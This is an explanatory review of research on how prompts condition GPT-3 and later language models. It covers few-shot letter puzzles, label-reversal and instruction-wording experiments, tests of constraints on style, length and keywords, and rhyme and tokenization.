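These two articles are extremes, since the team printed the ones that readers found hardest and easiest to identify as machine-written. Selection affected the wider set less. For each title, the model generated five articles, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human version. No one picked articles by quality, although an output that ended far too early was unlikely to be kept.

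### New words and corrected grammar

Sentences using newly invented words are better evidence of the prompt's influence than a poem about shadows. The web has plenty of poems about shadows, so GPT-3 could be reproducing a familiar kind of text with little help from the prompt. Brown and colleagues gave the model definitions of made-up words and asked for a sentence using each. They wrote the first answer themselves. The prompt defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania, and their example sentence described travellers in Africa seeing some very cute ones. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five more words. The team ran all five in one sitting, without omitting or retrying any.

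"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes all five sentences as correct or at least plausible uses of the made-up words. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about an uncle's gift that the speaker loves to play at home. The least natural sentence was for "screeg", which means to swing a sword at something. GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes" before going out for ice cream. It put the verb in the past tense but added a stray "h", and it wrote "screeghed at" although the definition uses the verb with a direct object.

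The prompt must have supplied the link between "Gigamuru" and playing music, unless the word was in the training text. The sentences are therefore better evidence of conditioning than the poems. But they use only part of each definition. A "Burringo" is a car that accelerates very fast, and GPT-3's sentence is about a father driving one to work, which would suit any car. A "yalubalu" looks like a big pumpkin, but the sentence would suit almost any vegetable.

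The yalubalu sentence also takes place on a trip to Africa. The definition of yalubalu doesn't mention Africa, so the setting probably came from the human-written sentence about whatpus. A model can pick up incidental details from an example in the prompt along with the task. If a prompt contained a poem about the sea and then asked for a poem about bankers, the new poem might mention boats.

For grammar correction, the prompt began with human corrections, set out as pairs labelled "Poor English input" and "Good English output". GPT-3 continued the pattern well in most of the printed cases. It turned "Today I have went to the store to buys some many bottle of water" into normal English. In a sentence about Mary arranging for John to rent a house cheap in St. Louis, it improved the word order but mistakenly dropped "cheap".

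The result is good English, so the mistake is apparent only when a reader compares it with the input. A correction should keep the meaning. The prompt's labels don't include this requirement, although the worked corrections suggest it. Brown and colleagues comment that the model's assumptions about what "good" means can lead it into errors. A poem about pirates is unusually safe from this kind of mistake because a reader can check its one stated constraint from the poem alone.

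### A larger collection, and how its author chose it

A writer who had already trained GPT-2 on poetry tested the base GPT-3 in June 2020 and published a much larger set of poems, parodies and dialogues. The prompts were often titles or introductions. One announced classic poems "reimagined and rewritten by an artificial intelligence". GPT-3 continued it with poems, then added explanations of neural networks and remarks attributed to researchers on why such systems could never be creative. These additions are a reasonable guess at what a web page with that heading would contain, and Brown and colleagues cut this kind of text from their samples.

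Literary parodies needed more prompting. The model would begin one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a preface. The writer fixed this by typing the first two or three sentences of an example parody, which GPT-3 finished before producing many more. The general advice was to imagine receiving the prompt with no context and ask what it would seem to be.

One test in the collection directly asked GPT-3 for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge in Scotland. The prompt presented the request as part of a dialogue between a human and an AI assistant that was good at writing poems. In the first attempt, GPT-3 wrote a few lines, including one about trains roaring across at night, and then repeated them over and over. A later attempt was fourteen lines long, but none of the lines mentioned the bridge, and many were taken with small changes from Gray, Marvell, Shakespeare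 and other famous poets. When the writer asked what the poem had to do with the bridge, GPT-3 replied that the poem was not about the Forth Bridge but was "on the subject of" it.

The writer also estimated that the largest GPT-2 produced one good poem in every 50 to 100, while GPT-3 produced about one in five, or perhaps one in three, once the prompt was working. That is a 10- to 33-fold increase in the share of poems worth keeping. If anything, the comparison understates the improvement, because GPT-3 had no extra training on poetry. But the estimates depend on the memory and taste of one person, who knew which model had written each poem. The writer guessed elsewhere that the published samples were on average the better of two, which is hard to reconcile with keeping one in three to five.

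The estimate of one in five doesn't measure how often GPT-3 met requests. It could be too low, because a writer choosing poems to show off would throw away a dull poem about pirates even though it met the request. For someone typing a request for the first time, it could be far too high, because it leaves out everything the model produced while the writer was still adjusting the prompt. We can't tell from the collection which error is larger.

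Selection can make a big difference to what readers see. Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs meet a request, an invented figure, and that a user generates five and posts the best. The chance that at least one of the five is good enough is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A reader who takes the posted samples as typical would conclude that the model succeeds 83% of the time. If the user also tries several prompts and posts samples only from the best one, the reader's estimate will be even higher, although the model is the same.

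OpenAI's service could also do some of the selecting, with a setting that generated several continuations and returned the one with the highest total probability. The writer found that using this setting for poems made repetition and recitation from memory more likely. Famous poems were difficult at any setting, and every attempt at a new version of "Jabberwocky" returned chunks of the original. Recited verse can be on topic, so anyone using a sample as evidence that GPT-3 can compose a poem should first search for its lines elsewhere.

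### What a failed prompt proves

The writer concluded from these experiments that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A good poem shows that at least one prompt can produce one, but a bad poem may be the fault of the prompt or the sampling settings. Two critics had collected GPT-3's supposed failures through *AI Dungeon*, a text-adventure game that used a modified version of the model. When another user put the same questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. OpenAI's "unlocks" claim relies on the same distinction between what a model can do and what a given prompt gets it to do.

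The rule is sound for long outputs such as poems. Twenty lines about shadows don't appear by accident, so a single sample proves that the model can write them. The rule works less well for short answers, where a correct yes or no could be a lucky guess and one success in many tries proves very little. It also shouldn't be used to dismiss every failure on the grounds that there is always another prompt to try. Repeated failure across many varied prompts is evidence against an ability, even though it can't rule the ability out. For instance, many users tried and failed to get GPT-3 to rhyme on demand, which is some evidence of a real limit, perhaps due to the way the model splits words into tokens.

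A successful prompt may also contain part of the answer. Someone who types the opening sentences of a parody has already chosen its genre, tone and target. The output shows that GPT-3 can continue a parody, but is weaker evidence that it can write one on request.

GG10's remark was about asking, so a failure after a plain request counts against it even if a cleverer prompt would have worked. Wilson's third attempt and the sonnet without a bridge are both such failures. They refute "makes sure" for the base model, but they don't show how often a plain request fails.

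## Controlled experiments: does the prompt carry the task?

Readers can't tell from published samples how much is due to the prompt and how much to luck or the taste of whoever chose them. An experiment can isolate the prompt's effect by keeping the weights and test questions the same and changing only the prompt. Brown and colleagues used this design throughout the GPT-3 paper, and other researchers soon used it to test which parts of a prompt matter. Most of their tasks have one right answer, so a program can mark them, but this also makes them rather unlike writing a poem.

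### The same model with three kinds of prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on each task with zero, one, and several worked examples. They drew new examples at random for every test question, so a high score can't be due to one unusually helpful set of examples.

Their most useful tasks for the pirate question are five kinds of letter puzzle, which they designed to be unlikely to appear in the training data. Each puzzle shows a distorted word followed by an equals sign, and the model has to write the original word next. They tested 10,000 common words for each kind of puzzle, and the few-shot prompts contained 100 solved examples.

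| Puzzle | Example | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo cycled letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, first and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Anagram, first and last letter fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
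| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

Each test used 10,000 words, so the sampling error is at most about one percentage point, too small to explain a rise from 8% to 67%. The weights were the same throughout, so the solved puzzles in the prompt must have caused the rise.

Reversing words is the exception: GPT-3 solved only 44 in 10,000, even after 100 examples had made the task clear, and some of those may have been palindromes such as "kayak". A person would probably find this the easiest of the five tasks, and unlike an anagram, a reversed word has only one solution. GPT-3 likely fails because it processes text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word each, and has no direct access to the letters inside them. A prompt can make a task clear without giving the model the ability to do it. For example, a prompt could make it obvious that a poem should rhyme,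 and the model could still write one that doesn't.

Brown and colleagues also plotted scores on the inserted-symbols puzzle against the number of examples, with and without a sentence describing the task. Both the description and additional examples raised the score, and larger models made better use of both. This is evidence that an instruction helps a base model. But because the comparison was between a relevant sentence and no sentence, it can't show whether the meaning of the sentence mattered or whether any line of text in that position would have helped.

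Model size made a large difference on other tasks too. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, while the 175-billion-parameter model solved 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores.

More examples didn't always help. On LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Nothing in a plain passage indicates that it should end after one more word, so an ordinary language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. The one-shot and few-shot prompts therefore presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions. GPT-3 needed several examples to benefit from this format, and the smallest model lost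 almost 20 points with it. Because the format changed along with the number of examples, these scores isolate the effect of adding examples less cleanly than the letter puzzles do.

### Learned from the prompt or recognised from training?

Brown and colleagues do not settle why examples help. GPT-3 might learn a new task "from scratch" as it processes the prompt, recognise a task it learned in training, or do something in between. They think it probably learns the letter-puzzle and made-up-word tasks from the prompt, while its ability to translate must come from training. Recognising the task would be enough for it to write a pirate poem.

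"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that GPT-3 learned the letter puzzles from the examples in its prompt, because it could rarely solve them without one. This is some evidence, but GPT-3 may also have failed because the instruction didn't make clear which of its existing skills to use. The web has plenty of anagrams with answers, so it could have learned to solve them during training.

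GPT-3 may simply have seen the test questions during training. Its developers had tried to remove them from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged the questions that overlapped with training text, usually by 13 words in a row, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. They flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

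PIQA and Winograd were exceptions. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the team flagged 29% of the questions, and the score fell by 3 points without them. On Winograd, a set of pronoun puzzles, they flagged 45%, and the score fell by 2.6%. They found 132 of the Winograd puzzles in the training data. They marked both results with an asterisk. For arithmetic, they searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17, far too few to explain GPT-3's few-shot score of 80.2%.

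These checks make it unlikely that GPT-3 was mostly reciting memorized answers. They don't show whether it learned the tasks from the prompt or recognized them from training, because the team searched the training data for the test questions, not for other examples of the same tasks. A page of different anagrams would not have been flagged, but it could still have taught the model to unscramble words.

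Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that worked examples often serve to locate a task the model has already learned. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. Their simplest prompt contained only the label "French:", the French sentence, and the label "English:". They compared it with their reproduction of OpenAI's prompts using BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

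| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple labels, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

With no examples, the simple labels scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten examples on Curie, and slightly lower on Babbage. The better evidence for recognition is that adding ten examples to the simple labels raised the score by only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie, because the layout had already made the task clear.

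A single example lowered the translation scores by more than five points. Reynolds and McDonell saw in the outputs that the model often treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. GPT-3 may have set its yalubalu sentence in Africa for a similar reason.

A large number of examples may still add something. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples were 36.4 and 38.3 for models that Reynolds and McDonell took to be the same size, higher than anything in their own tests. Reynolds and McDonell also report numbers for only one task, which everybody agrees GPT-3 learned in training. It would be more surprising if a simple label could replace the examples in the letter puzzles.

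Reynolds and McDonell also report that when the prompt was a plain instruction, "Translate French to English:", followed by a French sentence, the model's most common failure was to write another French sentence. They recommend a layout that leaves translation as the only reasonable continuation. The two labels do this without an instruction, much as "Poem:" did for the pirate request.

### Worked examples with the wrong answers

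If examples mainly help a model recognise the task, the answers in them may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this with six models, including the base version of GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples. One version gave the correct answers, and another gave answers picked at random from the possible ones.

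Random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all of the 12 set-ups (the team scored each model in two ways). The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The team ran GPT-3 on only 6 of their 26 datasets because of the expense.

Other changes to the examples hurt performance more when Min and colleagues tested them on GPT-J and MetaICL, two much smaller models. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the possible answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the answer directly. When the prompt contained only texts or only answers, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. So these models relied mainly on the layout, the kind of text and the range of possible answers, and much less on which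 answer went with which text.

With two possible answers, however, half of the random ones are right, so on balance the examples give no evidence for either the usual meaning of "positive" and "negative" or the reverse. A model that infers the task from the evidence, as in Xie and colleagues' theory, would then keep to the usual meaning. The small losses therefore don't show that the model ignores the answers. Reversing every answer is a harder test.

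Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples for each of two classes. They reversed a growing share of the answers in the prompt but still graded the model's answers against the correct ones, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 90.3% with no answers reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed. If it had switched every answer, it would have scored 9.7%.

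The accuracy of the base GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. The reversed examples cancelled the usual meanings of the words but did not replace them. This fits the results for random answers, and it rules out the stronger claim that the pairing between texts and answers had no effect on base GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to follow reversed examples to model size. Their best evidence comes from PaLM, a Google model that they tested in three sizes with the same training data. Their argument is partly circular for OpenAI's models, since they class even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" because it behaves like the small models. Something other than the number of parameters may separate GPT-3 from text-davinci-002.

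That difference isn't clearly due to instruction tuning either. With reversed answers, PaLM's score fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell clearly below chance. Tuning had made the usual meanings harder to override. But it helped the models learn meaningless answers such as "foo" and "bar", and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6% on that test.

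Later experiments have mostly supported the view that the answers in a prompt's examples matter. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that the open models LLaMA and Falcon usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" and found that models handled the swap much better with further training than with prompting alone. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used the prompt to get a model to reverse its labels for financial news, but this took substantially more examples than getting it to adopt a persona.

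Recent work on small models seems to conflict. The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that small models cannot flip their labels. Yet *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on some tasks. The papers may conflict partly because they measure success differently. A model that starts out giving the usual answers scores very badly against a reversed answer key, so its score can rise a lot while it still gives the usual answer most of the time.

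*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a 2023 distinction between task recognition and task learning that fits these results well. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from examples, which can work even when their answers are wrong. Task learning is picking up a pairing of inputs and answers that the model did not learn in training. One prompt can involve both, so Brown and colleagues' open question probably has a different answer for each task and model.

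### Instructions for a different task

A bare request for a pirate poem contains no examples, so the instruction's wording matters more to GG10's argument than the effect of wrong answers. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested the wording directly, mainly on the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates to join the two passages. Some contained a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that…"), some an instruction for another task ("Is this a sports news?"), and some an irrelevant sentence, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

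Each prompt gave the base GPT-3 16 solved examples, or 15 when the text ran too long. The model's median accuracy was 65.3% with proper instructions and 61.0% with irrelevant sentences. With misleading instructions, which described a different task, it was 65.0% when that task was related, such as spotting a paraphrase, and 61.7% when it was unrelated. These differences were not statistically significant. Scores were much lower, below 50%, only for prompts with no added text.

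Webson and Pavlick take this as evidence that GPT-3 doesn't use instructions as people do. But the test was too small to show that wording made no difference. Cost limited them to one run per template. Based on their published averages and the number of templates, proper instructions scored 2.1 points higher than irrelevant ones, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 points lower to 6 points higher. A 6-point difference would be substantial, since GPT-3 scored only about 15 points above chance.

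The solved examples also complicate the result, because they showed which question to answer regardless of the template's wording. To follow "Is this a sports news?", the model would have had to go against every example, and many people would trust the examples too. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction adds little when there are examples, but not what it does without them.

When Webson and Pavlick removed the examples, GPT-3 scored at chance with every instruction except the exact prompt that OpenAI had published. They suspect OpenAI picked that prompt because it worked. The result counts against plain instructions, but it is hard to interpret because GPT-3 may have failed to use the instructions or may simply have been poor at judging whether one passage implies another.

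Instruction-tuned models did much better without examples, so their results are easier to interpret. T0++, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, scored 78% on judging implication both when the prompt gave a proper instruction and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. If it had answered the grammar question, it would have scored 52.7%, since all the passages were grammatical.

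Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, later gave prompts of this kind to people. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English between the passages, people scored 79% on implication, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Doing the task despite an irrelevant sentence is therefore not evidence that a model treats instructions differently from a person. People seem to judge implication by default when the prompt gives them no relevant instruction.

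People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues chose passages where the stated question and the implication question had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0 on implication. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, while Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot. All the models tested here were tuned, so the comparison provides little evidence about the original GPT-3.

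Average accuracy can also miss effects of wording. If an irrelevant sentence turned ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the average would stay the same. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) calls this "Prediction Flips under Task-Irrelevant Context" in its subtitle. To find out whether a sentence affects the output, an experimenter has to compare the answers one by one.

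### From short answers to a poem

These experiments show that a prompt can greatly change what a fixed model writes, so GG10 was right that users can condition it. They are less informative about why a particular request works, because most of the evidence comes from prompts with several examples, where the layout and the range of answers can identify the task before the instruction makes any difference.

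The way researchers score classification tests also hides a common failure of base models, which is to respond to a question with another question. Webson and Pavlick counted GPT-3 as answering "yes" if it gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", even when another word was more probable than either. A model could get every question right on this measure and still fail in this way on most of them in ordinary use. The letter puzzles are closer to open writing because GPT-3 had to write out the word.

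In another respect, classification makes the instruction look less important than it is for a poem. A model choosing between two answers can ignore the instruction, do the most obvious task and often be right. It can't find a poem's topic that way. If a thousand topics were equally likely, a model that ignored the word "pirates" would write about pirates once in a thousand poems. The finding that wording hardly matters therefore can't extend to the word that names the topic, though it may well extend to "write a poem about", since the Wallace Stevens prompt got poems without those words.

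Min and colleagues did not test open writing, which they explain would be difficult because a wrong label is easy to make, but it is less clear what would count as a wrong poem that still looked like the right kind of text. The closest they came to poetry was a dataset for classifying the sentiment of verse. They cite work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on prompts whose examples include written-out reasoning. Reasoning borrowed from a different example made the results significantly worse, while wrong equations did less harm than expected. If the same is true of poems, an example poem on the wrong subject could do more harm than a bad poem on the right one.

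Webson and Pavlick also scored only a single word after each prompt, so their results can't show whether a model that starts a poem about pirates will still be writing about pirates twenty lines later.

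## Tests of explicit constraints: topic, form and count

A request for a poem about pirates constrains the text's form and topic. Both constraints are easier to meet than many others people set for poems. A model that writes good pirate verse may still fail when the user also wants exactly 100 words, alternate rhymes, or no use of the word "ship". Showing that GG10's point holds for constraints in general requires evidence from these harder ones.

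### Why a topic is easy to keep

Hundreds of words can help make a poem about pirates, but none of them is necessary, and one line about the weather does no harm. The topic also reinforces itself, because "mutiny" is more likely once "plank" and "captain" have appeared than it was after the title alone. To stay on topic, the model doesn't have to count how much it has written or plan how the poem will end.

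Exact length has none of these advantages. The model has to stop at one particular point, and to finish a sentence there it must keep count and choose its wording some way ahead. Metre limits every syllable, while rhyme limits the last word of a line to a small set, and the earlier words have to lead up to one of them. Finding out whether a network picks the rhyme word in advance requires measurements inside it.

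A ban on a word is hard to follow because it applies at every token and the prompt has to mention the word, which in ordinary text makes it more likely to appear again. A model can also avoid the word by chance. If "ship" had a 0.5% chance of appearing at each token of a pirate poem, a model that completely ignored the ban would still avoid the word in 47% of 150-token poems. An experimenter therefore has to compare the results with poems written without the ban.

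Constraints that apply to every line get harder as the poem gets longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula for a chain of reasoning steps, and it works equally well for lines of verse. If each of $N$ lines fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that all of them succeed is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a 14-line sonnet with a 95% success rate per line,

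$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

A sonnet has 14 lines, so a model that gets the metre right in 19 lines out of 20 would write a fully correct sonnet only about half the time. Keeping to a topic is easier because readers don't require every line to mention it. If each line had a 70% chance of mentioning something to do with pirates, all 14 lines would do so in only 0.7% of poems, but at least half of them would in 97%.

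The lines of a real poem aren't independent. A poem that breaks metre in one line is probably more likely to break it in another, which concentrates the failures in fewer poems and leaves more poems flawless. If each line has a 95% chance of success, anywhere from 30% to 95% of sonnets could be flawless, depending on how the failures cluster.

### Style and structure in text-davinci-002

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) directly tested constraints on open writing in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*. Their main model, which they call GPT-3, was the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

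One study treats a prompt as a set of constraints. For instance, "Create a short and funny joke about research" sets a document type (joke), a structure (short), a style (funny) and a subject (research). The researchers tested style and structure, which earlier work had found difficult. The pirate request sets only a document type and a subject, which they expected to be easier.

For each constraint, the researchers wrote a plain base prompt, such as a request for a passage about love that makes the reader feel angry. They then varied the wording and the subject, usually one at a time, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrasing. This gave 288 prompts. For each prompt, they generated ten outputs of up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 0.7.

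The style prompts covered seven features that librarians use when they recommend books: writing style, tone, mood, characterisation, pacing, plot and genre. Three crowd workers rated each output from −2 to 2 on how far it fulfilled the requested style. They didn't agree very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The structure prompts asked for a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, for something "short" or "long", or for a format such as an email. The team used a program to do the counting, checked its results by hand, and judged the formats themselves.

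The model was good at common tones. Passages about love scored 1.77 for "inspirational" and 1.70 for "bleak". But "humorous" passages averaged −0.11, stories with a "comedy" plot −0.23, and "satirical" passages −0.80. The workers had also rated how hard each prompt would be to answer, but their ratings were almost unrelated to the model's scores (a correlation of −0.15). For example, they expected a comedy plot to be easy and a dystopian story to be hard, but the model did well on dystopian stories and badly on comedy plots.

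When the model failed at a style, it often wrote about the style instead. When asked for a comedy about lovers, it wrote an unfunny story about a couple who each secretly want to be a comedian. When asked to make the reader angry, it explained that love can cause anger. Both outputs stayed on the topic of love, and someone who checked only for words related to comedy or anger would have passed them.

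Some constraints on content were harder to meet. Stories requested as "historical fiction" often had nothing historical in them, and those requested as "science fiction" often had no science fiction elements. Lu and colleagues suggest that "historical" and "science" appear in so many other kinds of writing that they are weak cues for the kind of story to write. "Pirates" is a more distinctive word, which probably helps.

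The subject also affected the style. A "functional" passage scored 1.67 when it was about writing a paper and 0.27 when it was about sunsets, while a "poetic" passage about sunsets scored 1.77. We would expect this from the document-type account, because few pages describe sunsets functionally, so "functional" and "sunsets" suggest different kinds of page.

The model did worst at counting. It missed the requested number of words, sentences or paragraphs 46% of the time when asked for five, 78% when asked for ten, and every time when asked for twenty, though most outputs were close to the right number. The failure rate rose slightly faster than it would have if each extra item had added the same independent risk, which would have given 71% at ten and 91% at twenty. Vaguer instructions about length worked better, but about 20% of the "long" outputs overlapped in length with the "short" ones.

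How well the model followed a format depended on the type of document. It laid out emails well, though it left out the signature one time in ten, and it mostly wrote properly formatted code. However, when asked for Python code that plays the card game war, it listed the steps of the game instead in nine outputs out of ten. Its academic papers rarely had sections. The team guesses that this is because web pages often label emails and code as such, while a paper's title seldom includes the words "academic paper". If so, putting "academic paper" in the prompt gave the model only weak evidence of the kind of document the user wanted.

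The team tried adding three things to seven of the style prompts: a definition of the style, one good example, and the same example with an explanation of why it was good. All three raised the average score, mainly by improving the humorous passages, but left it well short of the maximum. Smaller instruction-tuned models generally did worse. Temperature made little difference to the average, but at 0.4 all ten humorous passages about love began in one of two ways, so they gave little more information than two passages would. Five opened by calling love a pain in the neck and averaged −0.13, and the other five opened by calling it quite funny at times and averaged 1.4.

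The study's closest test of base models is a small trial with OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, three large public models that lacked the instruction training text-davinci-002 had received.

| Model | Unusable outputs | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0.77 |
| OPT | 53% | −0.94 |
| GLM-130B | 57% | −1.01 |
| BLOOM | 71% | −1.41 |

"Unusable" outputs, which included those that only repeated the prompt, were scored at −2. If both columns cover the same outputs, the usable ones averaged between 0 and 0.3, so these models met the constraints less well even when they produced a proper answer. The trial used only ten prompts and limited the public models to much shorter outputs, and their training data may also have been noisier. But the length limit alone probably doesn't explain why more than half the outputs were unusable. That result would be expected if a bare instruction doesn't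 lead a base model to predict an answer next.

### Keywords, positions and exact counts

Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, tested models on constraints that a program can check. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with six chat- or instruction-tuned open models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, from the LLaMA-2, Vicuna, Mistral and Falcon families. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met each constraint.

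| Constraint | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include all the given keywords | 97.3 | 94.9 | 84.2 |
| Use one given word before another | 92.3 | 91.4 | 52.1 |
| Put a given word in, say, the second sentence | 72.4 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
| Write exactly the requested number of words | 50.8 | 33.8 | 8.3 |
| Join two words by a given grammatical relation | 49.5 | 47.0 | 35.5 |
| Write exactly the requested number of sentences | 28.5 | 33.4 | 29.6 |

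Of these constraints, keywords are the closest to a topic, since a word can go anywhere in the sentence, but errors still compound. GPT-3.5 included 98.7% of the individual keywords, but only 94.9% of its sentences contained every keyword requested. If each prompt had four keywords, as one of the printed examples does, independent errors would give 0.987⁴, or 94.9%. The same calculation is within about three points of the actual score for all eight models.

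The open models did no better than chance on word order. GPT-4 got sentence length wrong half the time, but was off by only 0.6 words on average, while LLaMA-2-13B-Chat was off by about 7. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide this difference.

Chen and Wan also had the open models count the words in sentences they had already written. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's counts had a correlation of 0.998 with the true counts, but it had written the requested number of words only 6.1% of the time. A high correlation doesn't guarantee exact counts, but the model clearly had good information about the length of a finished sentence and couldn't use it to end a sentence at the requested length. Sampling never revises a token, so a mistake the model can detect afterwards stays in the sentence.

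Together, the two studies suggest a rough order of difficulty for the tuned models of 2022 and 2023. The easiest constraints were topics with distinctive words and familiar formats such as email, followed closely by required keywords and common tones. Word order came next, though only for the better models, and then placing words in particular sentences. Exact counts and humour were among the hardest. The order is rough because the studies scored their outputs differently and models differ. GPT-4, for example, was much better at putting a word in the right sentence than at writing the right number of sentences, while GPT-3.5 was about equally poor at both.

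### Rhyme, and what tokens hide

The writer who published the large collection of GPT-3's poems in 2020 blamed its trouble with rhyme on tokens, which are also the likely cause of its failure to reverse words. Rhyming words such as "blue" and "through" may have no token in common, and nothing in their tokens indicates that they rhyme. The model can learn this only indirectly, from which tokens appear at the ends of paired lines, and it has to learn an enormous number of such pairs.

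The samples fit that explanation. GPT-3 could define rhymes and puns, but after setting up a pun correctly, it would choose a word with the wrong sound. It managed common rhymes that it could have memorised, but failed when users asked for unusual ones or specified the words. In related tasks, anagrams seemed to go better with a space between the letters, and acrostics, where the first letters of the lines spell a word, worked only when the prompt set those letters out separately.

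The same writer also tried to fix rhyme by spacing out the letters and adding pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet, but these attempts failed. The trials were informal, but they make tokenization a less convincing explanation for bad rhymes than for bad spelling. English spelling is also an unreliable guide to sound ("cough" and "though" don't rhyme), and a poet has to steer each line towards the rhyming word, which would be difficult even for a model that knew every pronunciation.

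The writer was too pessimistic in expecting larger models to bring only minor improvements. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle the sounds of Chinese, traces the progress from early neural networks that struggled with rhyme to GPT-3.5, whose poems readers rated above human ones for rhythm. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write over 1.1 million poems in 15 forms. They found that the models had substantial rhyming abilities but rarely used them fully, relying on a few rhymes, words and opening phrases.

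They also found that larger models used a wider range of rhymes. This fits the idea that models learn rhymes pair by pair, since a bigger network can store more pairs. So hiding the sound of words makes rhyme hard to learn, but apparently not impossible. Their models were "aligned", meaning developers had trained them further after pretraining, so the poems don't show how well a base model would rhyme.

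Models that can rhyme can still break other rules of verse. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models failed to follow rules of sound and rhythm consistently. The paper studies Tang poetry, which has strict patterns of tone as well as metre, so a single wrong syllable can violate the pattern.

### Current scores on checkable instructions

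Researchers now test whether models follow constraints mainly by using sets of prompts whose responses a short program can check. The best known set is IFEval, from 2023. According to *LIFT* (2026), it has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on it.

Part of that success came from developers training on IFEval's constraints, of which there are only 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test that adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 requests from real users. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. The results for Tülu 3, an open instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, show which constraints were difficult. Pyatkin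 and colleagues scored it before and after extra training in which a program rewarded it for meeting constraints, none of them from the 58 new types.

| Type of constraint | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formatting | IFEval | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Upper or lower case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Counting items | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 |
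| Unusual formatting | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Rules for sentences | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 |
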